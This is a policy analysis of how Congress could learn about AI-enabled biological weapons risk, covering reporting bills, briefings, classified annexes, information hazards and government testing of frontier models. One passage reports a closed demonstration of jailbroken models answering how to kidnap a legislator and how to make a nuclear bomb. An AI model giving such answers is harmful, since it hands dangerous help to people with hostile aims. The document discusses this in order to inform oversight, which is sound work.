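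None of these five bills would tell a committee everything it needs to know. A better bill would combine the forward-looking question and costed proposals in S. 4363, the duty to publish in H.R. 1736 and the narrow secrecy rule in H.R. 7058. It would also require evidence of uplift, which none of the five does. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will soon have a chance to redraft them.

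### The report a president ordered

President Biden, not Congress, ordered the main published government report on this subject. He signed an executive order on AI in late October 2023, three months after senators introduced S. 2399. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order called for a report to the president that would assess which AI models might pose CBRN risks and recommend what to do about them. The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished writing the 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department published it on 21 June.

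The Department of Homeland Security warned mainly that wide access to advanced AI could give hostile actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The department still saw laboratory access as a hurdle for attackers, but said that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed, as Defense One reported in *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

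The fullest press account, FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, is mostly about institutions. It reports that AI companies approached safety differently and had uneven access to experts on biological and chemical threats. It also reports that existing biological and chemical security rules had known limitations and that no overarching legal framework covered AI research. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop that the leading developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

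The department's recommendations followed from this diagnosis, and all of them depended on others to adopt them. The department wanted agreed standards for testing language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers, and a common framework for outside testing before release. It suggested keeping some sensitive data, such as sequence information linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that AI could train on. It also proposed "know your customer" checks for high-risk tools and services, and threat training for testers who had passed background checks.

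The order produced a finished report from the department within six months, while S. 2399 sat in committee. For Congress, though, it was a poor substitute for a statutory report. Legislators had not chosen the question, and the report was not addressed to them. The public waited about two months to see the text, a delay that FedScoop linked to apparent suggestions from presidential advisers. Nobody had a lasting duty to update the findings as models improved, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. H.R. 1736 would give the same department a yearly reporting duty that only another law could remove, but it would not require an assessment of the models themselves, as Biden's order had.

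### Whether reports are worth requiring

The best argument for requiring reports by law is that they leave a record. Readers could see that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons between April and June 2026 because the company had published both versions. A series of government reports would allow the same comparison, so readers could see when an agency had changed its assessment and whether it had explained why.

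Supporters also argue that a deadline makes officials decide things they would otherwise put off. Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026 is a current test of that claim. It requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, co-chaired by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on where advanced AI is heading, what adversaries may do with it and how to counter the threats. The section is not specifically about biology, but legislators could easily request a biological assessment in the same form.

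In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) think the requirement could push the Pentagon into planning it would otherwise neglect. The Pentagon's programmes compete fiercely for leaders' attention, and similar committees have prompted action on software and autonomous systems. But they write that the requirement could fail because the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and obliges it to meet only once every three months. It might therefore meet only three or four times before the report is due. Busy principals may also pass the work to subordinates, who can produce a document that satisfies Congress but does not address the hard disagreements.

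The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it had done so. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, but the law did not require an announcement, so it gave Congress no way to see whether the deadline was met. Senator Jim Banks had written to the defence secretary in March asking for a staff briefing on the plans, and Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could improve the odds of success. They also want Congress to keep pressing after the report arrives, because the committee will exist for another 11 months with nothing further to deliver.

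Critics fairly complain that agencies treat reports as a box to tick, but much of the problem is how the laws are drafted. Congress could provide staff and money for a required report and have the agency send a short notice when work begins. If the agency were late, Congress would still have to rely on letters, hearings and its other powers.

Vague wording is a related problem. Basumallik and colleagues criticise the neighbouring section 1533, on assessing the Pentagon's own AI models, for using terms such as "governance structures" without defining them. They accept that some looseness is sensible, because a technical standard written into a statute can go out of date and be hard to change. A committee can address both concerns by asking an exact question and leaving the method open. If a law asked about "AI-enabled biological threats", an agency could fill its report with generalities.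 This would be harder if the law asked how much current models help people with some scientific training, what evidence supports the answer and what evidence is missing.

The hardest objection to answer is that Congress already asks for too many reports. Another yearly assessment would add to thousands of others, and the few government scientists who understand both AI and virology would spend part of their time writing it. Congress sometimes cuts reporting requirements. Section 616 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would repeal or trim 18 provisions for reports and briefings on subjects from software licensing to illicit attempts to acquire satellites. The Senate Intelligence Committee calls these requirements unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. But at least six sections in the same bill's AI title would create new reports or briefings.

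Congress need not forgo a report on biological risk because of this, since such a report matters more than most of what agencies write. But it has good reason to build on an existing document, as S. 4363 does, and to include an end date. Section 705 of the intelligence bill would require twice-yearly reports on new uses of AI by the intelligence agencies until 1 October 2032, when Congress would have to decide whether it still wanted them.

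### How fast a report goes out of date

A report on AI can be out of date before it arrives. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks, mainly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold during a one-year wait for a report.

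| Wait | Growth in task length | Where such a wait could arise |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | About 3 times | The strategy under S. 501, or the first report under H.R. 7058 |
| 1 year | About 10 times | The first report under H.R. 1736 |
| 18 months | About 32 times | An incident reported under H.R. 1736 |
| 2 years | About 100 times | The analysis under S. 4363, if the latest threat assessment has just gone out |

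A delay of 18 months could occur because each report only has to cover the previous calendar year. If H.R. 1736 became law on 1 July 2027, the report due in July 2028 would have to cover 2027, so the department would not have to mention an attempted attack in January 2028 until July 2029.

These figures illustrate the pace of AI but do not forecast progress in biology. Software tasks are easy to check, and a model can do them from start to finish on a computer. Someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which improve at the software rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. A tenfold increase in task length also does not mean a tenfold increase in danger. Anthropic's scores on the Virology Capabilities Test barely moved between April and September 2026, while task length at the software rate would have grown more than two and a half times.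 The flat scores may reflect a limit of the test, but they are still a reason not to apply the software rate to virology.

Even if biological capabilities grow far more slowly, a two-year wait is too long for a report on what models can do. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar complaint about section 1533, which gives the Pentagon until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems. They also warn that Congress sometimes sets deadlines too short to meet. The Active Site laboratory trial took more than a year, so an agency with 180 days could not run a new trial of that size. It would have to rely on quick tests and studies published by others.

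The sensible deadline therefore depends on the question. Test scores become outdated within months, and an agency could update them twice a year in a few pages. An account of gaps in hospital capacity or in the law will probably still be mostly right two years later. S. 2399 sets no deadline, and each of the other four bills requires the whole assessment or strategy to be delivered at one time, so the department must either rush the parts that need more time or hold back the parts it finishes early.

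### Deadlines and triggers

Congress can also tie a report to an event. Section 709 of the Senate intelligence bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a written analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses the export of advanced AI chips, chip-making equipment or the trained weights of an American AI model. The same requirement would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The analysis would cover ten subjects, including the receiving country's export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, and the likely uses of the technology.

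Section 709 does not concern biology, but its design is interesting because it requires officials to assess an export before deciding on it, when the assessment can still change the outcome. Under a yearly deadline, they might approve a risky export in February and assess it in December. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA has a weaker trigger. The Pentagon must tell Congress, with reasons, within 30 days after it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, so Congress has no chance to influence the decision beforehand.

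Section 709 also shows how a reporting requirement can go wrong. It has no exception for small or routine exports, so every licence would need its own analysis and a 90-day wait. If there were many applications, intelligence analysts would probably start copying paragraphs from one assessment to the next. Exports to allies would be delayed too, although the section's statement of policy favours exporting American AI to them.

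A law could require a report on biological risk when a developer releases a new frontier model or announces that a model has crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Releases are easy to observe but happen so often that an agency might never catch up. Company thresholds would lead to fewer reports, but a developer that rewrote its threshold, as Anthropic did, could unintentionally delay the report. A score set by government testers would be a more stable trigger, provided that the testers had access to the model.

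Another drawback of triggers is that if nobody notices the triggering event, no report falls due and nobody knows that one is missing, whereas a missed calendar deadline is easy to spot. A law on biological risk would do better to use both, requiring a short assessment every six months and an extra one within a few weeks if government testers find a marked jump in what a model can do.

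## Briefings and classified reporting

Officials can brief Congress within days of a new test result, while a report required by law may take a year to arrive. In a briefing, legislators can also ask the people who ran the test what the result means. Both briefings and classified reports let officials share information with Congress that they would not publish, but most legislators, and nearly everyone else, may never learn what was disclosed.

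### Who is in the room

The widest briefings are open to every member of one house. On 22 April 2026 the House homeland security committee invited all representatives to a closed-door demonstration of AI models without their safeguards. A counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security ran it. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico story reprinted by the committee, reports that members could try the models themselves. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Such a session reaches people who will vote on a bill but would never read a report on the subject. However, presenters must pitch it to the least informed person present. The organisers also hid the models' names, so members could not tell whose products they had seen.

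A briefing for one committee can go into more detail. In May 2026 Anthropic briefed the same committee in private and, as CyberScoop reported, showed members live how Mythos finds software flaws. Someone familiar with the session told Government Executive (2026) that members also discussed China's access to chips and safeguards for advanced models. Committee members can act on what they hear because they write bills on the subject and can call the company back.

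Staff briefings get the least attention but may matter the most, because staff draft the questions and the bills. Members learn from these briefings only what their staff pass on. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a House committee's staff a classified briefing on their new models with hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

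The smallest briefings are for a few leaders. The law lets the president limit notice of an especially sensitive covert action to the "Gang of Eight", meaning the two party leaders in each house and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. Section 6521 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) created a similar arrangement, requiring the FBI to tell party leaders and the heads of four committees when it opens a counterintelligence investigation of a candidate or officeholder. Such narrow notice makes sense for a secret about one person. If a finding about AI and biology were shared this narrowly, the leaders would know why Congress should act but could not explain it to the members whose votes they needed.

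### Required and requested briefings

A required briefing is a legal duty, like a required report. In section 6614 of the same act, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to brief committees on how intelligence agencies would help the rest of government when foreign adversaries try to acquire biological data. The director also had to say what extra money or powers the agencies would need to do this. The law names the committees on intelligence, defence, spending, foreign affairs, justice and finance. It does not name the health committees, even though the subject is biological data.

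An official can satisfy such a provision with a superficial presentation, because the law specifies the topic but not how detailed the presentation must be. Congress could, for instance, ask that the scientist who ran the tests attend and that the agency leave a written summary.

Members usually request briefings by letter, and an agency that ignores the letter breaks no law, so getting a briefing depends on goodwill or pressure. On 14 September 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests frontier models, how it keeps technology from China, and how it would defend hospitals and power grids against AI-enabled cyberattacks. He did not list biology separately. His statement gave no date and named no officials who would attend, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026),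 a local news report. Three weeks later the administration's testing framework was still secret and Democrats were still asking about it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

Members can also invite outsiders, as they do when the National Academies brief them on a study. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing for 16 September with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). A new House caucus on AI safety, with 26 founding members, plans to hear from developers, independent experts and officials, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Such sessions are easy to arrange, but outside experts cannot reveal the results of secret government tests.

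### Briefings tied to milestones

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching each significant milestone in the law. The table uses the dates that Basumallik and colleagues list and assumes that all four milestones count as significant.

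| Milestone | Deadline | Latest briefing, if the Pentagon is on time |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the team | 1 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Choose leads for specialised areas | 1 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish the assessment method | 1 June 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Finish assessing major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | 31 January 2028 |

Congress therefore gets several chances to object while the work is under way. If members learn in July 2027 that the method ignores biological misuse, they have six months to press for a change before the Pentagon finishes its assessments. A single report in 2028 would come too late for that. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress put similar briefings into future AI provisions because capabilities and risks can jump unexpectedly.

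The design has two weaknesses. The 30 days start when the Pentagon reaches a milestone, so if the team runs late, the briefing does too. The milestones are also administrative steps, so if a model made a worrying advance in August 2027, the law would not require the team to brief anyone until it had finished its assessments, perhaps in January 2028.

The section could also miss important biological models, because it requires the Pentagon to assess only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department and are not solely for research. A biological design model that 20 defence scientists use would not qualify, even though it might be the one Congress most needs to hear about.

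As with reports, a law on biology could combine a fixed date with a trigger, such as the end of a government test of a new model, but it would need careful drafting. Sections 707 and 708 of the Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) commission research on other AI risks and require a briefing 180 days after enactment or 30 days after the research ends, whichever comes first. The research may start as late as 90 days after enactment, so officials could have to present "findings" after three months of work, and neither section requires a second briefing on the final results. Requiring a briefing on both dates would solve this.

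### Who may read classified material

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, because holding office makes them eligible to see classified material. House members must first take an oath of secrecy. Agencies and committees still decide whether a member needs to see particular material. Staff must hold a clearance at the right level, and most staff in members' personal offices do not have one.

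Agencies may put the secret part of a report in a classified annex, and senators also request this in letters. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the office of Sen. Schiff, requested an unclassified answer from the administration within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Committees also write annexes. The Senate Intelligence Committee sends the annex to its report on the 2027 bill to the president and to both houses' appropriations committees.

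Senators outside the intelligence committee may also read the annex, subject to the committee's rules and to Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976. Under the resolution, the committee records who has received its classified information, and senators who have read it may discuss it only in a closed session of the Senate. Representatives outside the House intelligence committee must ask that committee for access, and it can refuse.

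This access is of limited use in practice, because a senator typically reads the document in a secure room, without a specialist to consult, and cannot take it away. Few senators will read a technical annex on virology under these conditions unless a colleague has told them it matters.

Committee members cannot always get their concerns debated. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden tried to amend the annex to the 2027 bill over concerns about certain secret activities. The chairman ruled that Wyden had missed the filing deadline, and the Senate Intelligence Committee upheld the ruling nine to eight. Wyden wrote that in more than 25 years on the committee he could not recall it refusing to consider such an amendment. Outsiders cannot judge whether his concerns were justified, because the activities are secret.

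Cleared committees can also receive incomplete information. The House intelligence committee complained in its 2027 bill about the "opaqueness" of some agencies' budget papers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

The Senate committee has a better arrangement for threats to satellites. It holds a yearly briefing with the heads of the spy-satellite agency and the Space Force, at the highest level of classification and with access to all related secret programmes. It also values "one-time read-ins", which give someone access to a secret programme without permanent clearance for it. A yearly briefing on AI and biology could use the same rules, with members of the health committees read in for the day.

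### What the 2027 intelligence bill would add

Three sections of the Senate bill, one on biological intelligence and two on AI security, could produce useful knowledge about biological risk, but none would bring much of it to Congress.

Section 614 requires the Director of National Intelligence to decide which US agencies would benefit from anonymised biological data and intelligence, and to send it to them. The priority is to detect dangerous pathogens early and trace their origins. The Senate Intelligence Committee's summary says the section covers only "elements of the IC" (the intelligence agencies), but the bill's wording is broad enough to include the health department. The wider reading would be far more useful, because health officials would have to respond to an outbreak. The section does not mention AI or require a report or briefing to Congress.

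Section 701 would have the National Security Agency run a three-year trial of sharing intelligence with AI developers that supply the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The threats covered by the trial include foreign adversaries' attempts to use AI products to "design or develop weapons systems", which could include biological ones. The agency could share classified intelligence by using tear lines, which are marked breaks in a classified document below which analysts put a version that people with less access may read.

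Congress would get one report on the trial, up to three years and three months after the bill became law. The report would go to the intelligence committees and assess whether the sharing had worked, rather than describe the threats it had revealed. Cleared employees of an AI company could therefore learn, years before a senator on the health committee, that a hostile state was trying to misuse their model. The senator might never learn of it.

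Section 704 would have the agency's AI security centre open a secure test-bed where outside researchers could examine models before release, with the developers' consent. Other federal agencies could pay to use it. The centre would use the results to advise developers on threats, including weapons design, but would not have to report anything to Congress. It could restrict what researchers published, but only to protect classified information or company secrets. That rule sensibly protects open research in most fields but leaves a gap in biology, where a result could be dangerous without being classified or a company secret.

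The committee's comments on the bill cover foreign misuse of AI at length. The committee directs counterintelligence officials and the FBI to exchange threat information with AI companies and researchers, and it favours faster clearances or one-time read-ins for those companies and researchers. None of the comments deals with AI and biology together, though the classified annex might.

Section 6612 of the 2026 defence act requires a plan for declassifying or downgrading intelligence on foreign efforts to weaponise biotechnology, so that agencies, allies and companies can use it. The intelligence, armed services and homeland security committees are due to receive the plan and three yearly progress reports. The law does not list legislators among the recipients of the intelligence itself. Adding them would take a small amendment and would help members outside those committees.

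### What Congress has heard about biology

The best-documented recent briefings on AI and biological threats went to the executive branch. OpenAI held a series of briefings for the White House and about six agencies in 2026, according to *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post article.

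Public accounts of the spring briefings in Congress concern hacking, terrorism and competition with China. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly briefs congressional staff on "model capabilities and their national security implications", which may well include biology. But it is hard to find a public record from 2025 or 2026 of CAISI, an intelligence agency or a company briefing Congress specifically on frontier models and biological weapons. Such briefings may have happened, since officials have no general duty to announce closed sessions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Congress is uninformed on the subject or has not disclosed what it knows.

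### Whether briefings inform or mislead

The main advantage of briefings is speed. A yearly report could have missed the fall in Anthropic's confidence about novel weapons between April and June 2026. Officials may also be franker in private. A tester might admit to a committee that the government has no good way to measure uplift, which would probably be edited out of a published report. Legislators can also ask questions immediately. If they hear that a model "poses risks", they can ask which users it helps and how anyone knows.

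Frank statements are much less valuable if nobody can check them later. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point to the nine closed forums on AI that Schumer organised in 2023, for which the Senate has released no comprehensive public record. They argue that this secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills, because the press and the public did not understand why the bills were needed. That is hard to prove, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations and plenty of bills fail after public hearings. Their complaint about the missing record is stronger, because nobody can now check which of the executives' predictions came true. Committees could address it and still meet in private by keeping a transcript and publishing a short summary afterwards.

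Vivid demonstrations carry a different danger. After the April session on unprotected models, Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Representative Gabe Evans said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The session showed that a model without safeguards will answer such questions, but not that the answers were right or that anyone could have carried them out. Most participants in the Active Site study who had AI still failed the core tasks. A similar biological demonstration could easily frighten members into passing a bad law unless someone in the room could explain the difference between an answer and uplift.

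Members also depend heavily on whoever briefs them. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants Congress to meet with top AI executives, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Executives know their models well, but they have a stake in what Congress does. Officials have interests too, and may know less than members would expect from their titles. The White House biosecurity team had about 30 people at the end of the Biden administration. UNN relayed that by August 2026 a handful were left, including a part-time employee of RAND and a junior fellow without access to classified information. A White House official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration's commitment to the issue was "clear and ongoing", but did not address questions about the staff changes.

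The obvious remedy for a one-sided briefing is to invite people who disagree. At a private gathering described by Rep. Min's office, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged lawmakers to fund safety research. A former Pentagon official at the same event stressed national security dangers. Lawmakers have more trouble getting a second opinion on classified findings, because few people outside the responsible agency are allowed to see them. Cleared scientists at the national laboratories are probably the best source.

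Committees also have few staff who could ask a virologist a hard follow-up question. Committees could prepare questions with outside biologists, who would not need to see the classified answers. They could also arrange one-time access to classified information for a few of those biologists, as the Senate committee wants for AI researchers.

Briefings are well worth having if the committee also has a transcript, a second opinion and some expert help. They can help it learn whether something has changed or decide what to ask for in a law. They are a poor basis for the law itself, because members who did not attend would have to take the case for it on trust.

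### A finding too dangerous to publish

Suppose government testers find that a widely available model reliably helps partly trained people solve a problem that used to stop them from making a biological weapon. If the testers publish the finding, they create an information hazard (a risk from spreading true information) by telling attackers which model to use and what to use it for. If they tell only the intelligence committees, other legislators will vote on AI safeguards, DNA screening and vaccine funding without this key finding.

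Legislators and attackers mostly need different information, which limits the conflict between disclosure and secrecy. A legislator needs to know whom the model helps, by how much, how sure the testers are and what would reduce the danger. An attacker wants the name of the model, the questions to ask and the answers. The main overlap is the model's name, and how long to withhold it depends on whether anyone can fix the problem. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard within days or weeks, after which the testers can safely publish much more. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so secrecy about it may have to last longer. Legislators also need the finding more in that case, because the only remaining defences are outside the model, such as DNA screening.

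Classification is poorly suited to information about AI-enabled biological risk. Executive branch rules let officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's discovery may fall outside them. Classification can also keep a warning from people who could use it, such as state health officials and firms that make DNA. The secrecy rule in H.R. 7058 is too narrow because it covers only intelligence sources and methods, which leaves no proper place in the report for a dangerous biological detail. A law on biological risk should add one exception, for details that would materially help an attacker.

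A system for limited sharing has to be in place before a dangerous result appears, as an earlier attempt at partial release showed. In late 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on bird flu. Officials looked for a way to give those details only to people with a good reason to see them, but they did not find a workable one in time. The following spring the board reviewed revised papers and dropped its objection, and the journals published both.

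For Congress, such a system could give each group of readers the part it needs:

| Reader | What they would receive | What they would not receive |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The general conclusion, how sure the testers are, and the government's response | The model's name until a fix is in place; any method |
| Every member of Congress | The model, the users it helps, the size of the effect and the possible remedies | The test questions and the model's answers |
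| Cleared members and staff of the intelligence, health and commerce committees | The test design and scores, and intelligence on who might exploit the finding | The model's answers |
| A few cleared scientists whom Congress chooses | Everything, so that they can check the conclusion | Nothing |

A secret shared with 535 legislators might leak, so the plan has to limit the harm a leak would do. Members would never receive the questions or answers, and a leaked model name would do limited harm if the company were already close to a fix. The harm would be greater and more lasting with a downloadable model, so leaders might reasonably withhold its name from most members, provided they still shared the rest of the information.

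A more serious worry is that agencies could abuse the power to withhold information. An agency that had failed to test a model for a year could call the result hazardous to hide the delay. Officials should therefore have to give a written reason for each thing they withhold, and the cleared scientists should be able to tell the committees if they disagree. Each restriction should lapse after, say, six months unless the agency justifies it again. As a last resort, the Senate intelligence committee can vote under Senate Resolution 400 to publish classified information, and can take the matter to the full Senate if the president objects.

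Even then, members who know the details could not fully explain their votes, and voters would have to trust a conclusion they could not check. No arrangement of annexes solves this problem, but publishing a guide for attackers or letting most of Congress legislate in ignorance would be worse. In the rare case where even the general conclusion would help an attacker, briefing only congressional leaders is defensible for a few weeks, if the law sets the date on which the rest of Congress must be told.

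## Testing programmes and access to company data

An agency knows little about a frontier model unless the developer gives it access. If companies withhold test results, records of misuse and the versions of their models without safeguards, the agency's assessment of biological risk will be mostly guesswork, even if a law requires the report by a certain date and officials honestly answer every question when they brief Congress.

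### What CAISI can do now

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so a future secretary could probably shrink or redirect it without a vote.

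The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has weak legal powers. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can write voluntary standards but cannot issue or enforce binding rules. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that CAISI can assess advanced models for national security risks, but only if developers agree. Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025) that developers may also share the results of their own safety tests with CAISI, but that no federal law requires them to.

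CAISI therefore relies on agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Under the new agreements, the developer gives CAISI access to a model for testing before its public release, and CAISI can test it again afterwards. Biological testers need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which the developer may supply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements also provide for research into AI capabilities and security, according to the official announcement reposted in OrangeSlices'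 *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can warn the developer and the rest of the executive, but it cannot order the developer to delay the release.

Congress is not a party to these agreements, so it learns the results only if CAISI or the developer shares them or if it requests them through one of its other tools.

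One advantage of the voluntary system is that the government could set it up without waiting for a law. Another is that engineers who want the tests to go well can show officials how to get the best performance from a model, whereas compelled companies might do the minimum. But a developer that can withdraw can also decide how long the testers get and which version they see. LawAI described voluntary commitments as obliging companies to share only what they want, when they want. CAISI may also be reluctant to criticise a company whose cooperation it will need for the next model.

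### What the public knows about its biological tests

CAISI has worked with frontier developers to test chatbots for biological uplift, and Pannu praised it for doing so. Very little of this work is public. In late 2024, under its old name, CAISI published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had run jointly with its British counterpart. Both tests included biological tasks. Public CAISI reports on the biological abilities of models released in 2026 are hard to find.

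CAISI may have good reasons not to publish its test results, since a detailed report could be an information hazard and some results may be classified. But an outsider cannot tell whether CAISI tested a given model and found nothing, tested it and kept the findings secret, or never tested it for biology at all. A one-line public notice giving the model's name, the date and the subjects tested would show whether biology was covered without helping an attacker.

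The gap is wider for biological AI models. Pannu told Congress in December 2025 that these models and automated laboratory systems had not received the same government testing as chatbots, and that developers often released new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

### A new review that leaves biology out

Under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order also directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks, and War on the Rocks notes that it explicitly disclaims any mandatory scheme. Companies seem willing to take part. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all agreed to a 30-day examination, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models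 against exploitation* (2026).

The new review covers only cybersecurity. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues criticise it for omitting other potentially catastrophic risks, including biological ones. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended testing frontier models for CBRN as well as cyber risks, so the omission probably reflects the review's timing rather than a settled view that biology is unimportant. Officials were alarmed that spring by how well Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws.

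Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August and have kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

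In late 2026 the government has two voluntary ways to examine a frontier model before release, and only CAISI's agreements could cover biology. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also found that the government has no common framework for judging the dangers of the biological data used to train models. Because the government has no right to see frontier models, and biological models are not routinely tested, it cannot have a comprehensive, current assessment of the risk. If Congress asked an agency for one, the agency could compile what others had published and add some classified intelligence, but even a well-worded request would not enable it to fill the gaps by itself.

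### Making testing compulsory

#### An office that could say no

The strictest recent proposal was the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, from Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues in late 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and required developers of frontier models to submit their evaluation results before release. The office could have reviewed models, re-reviewed them later and, in some cases, prohibited their use. It would have focused mainly on CBRN and cyber risks.

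The bill would have solved the access problem, because a developer that withheld its results could not expect approval. But it would also have made the office responsible for deciding whether a product could go on sale, which would have given companies a much stronger reason to dispute worrying scores. Congress would still have had to get the results from the office. The bill never reached a committee vote and lapsed when that Congress ended.

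#### The Energy Department programme

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is the closest current equivalent. It would set up an Energy Department programme to evaluate frontier models before release, and would require developers to supply the information needed. The programme would cover help with CBRN weapons, misuse for hacking, model theft, loss of control and how easily safeguards can be bypassed.

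The Energy Department is a sensible choice for biology because it runs the national laboratories. However, CAISI has the relationships with developers, and two separate test programmes could compete for the same few experts. Congress could avoid this by having CAISI deal with the companies while the laboratories do the biological work.

S. 2938 would also give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, based on what it learned from the tests. This would be more useful than a score alone, because legislators would see the evidence and proposals together. But the recommendation would cover every kind of AI risk and might devote only a few pages to biology. As of August 2026, no committee had voted on the bill.

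#### Authority over a few biological models

Pannu's proposal addresses a different problem, which is that developers do not know what to test for because nobody has agreed which abilities of a biological AI model are dangerous enough to need oversight. Pannu wants Congress to give CAISI the authority to define these "capabilities of concern" for a narrow set of models, and the staff to revise the list at least every six months. CAISI would also develop ways to evaluate biological models before developers build them and again before they release them. The results would determine the safeguards. For example, the developer of a model that could reliably design working viruses might have to keep the model's code and trained weights private.

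The narrowness is the best part of the idea, because most biological models are harmless research tools, and a rule covering all of them would burden thousands of scientists for very little gain in safety. Testing before release also matters more here than for a chatbot. The developers of Evo 1, the forerunner of Evo 2, left some virus data out of its training as a precaution, but other researchers later added the data by training the published model further. A test of the original model alone would have missed this, so CAISI would need to ask what a model could do after such changes.

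Congress would still have to decide what happens when a university refuses to submit a model. It would also have to add a reporting duty, since none of Pannu's five main recommendations is a report to Congress. CAISI could send Congress a short notice each time it revised its list, explaining what had changed and why. These notices would take little work to write and would keep legislators regularly informed of the direction of the science.

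### Assessors who work for neither side

The leading bill in the House would rely mainly on private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a much larger draft called the Great American AI Act. The sponsors' summary, as described in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), lists model cards, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that grow with company size.

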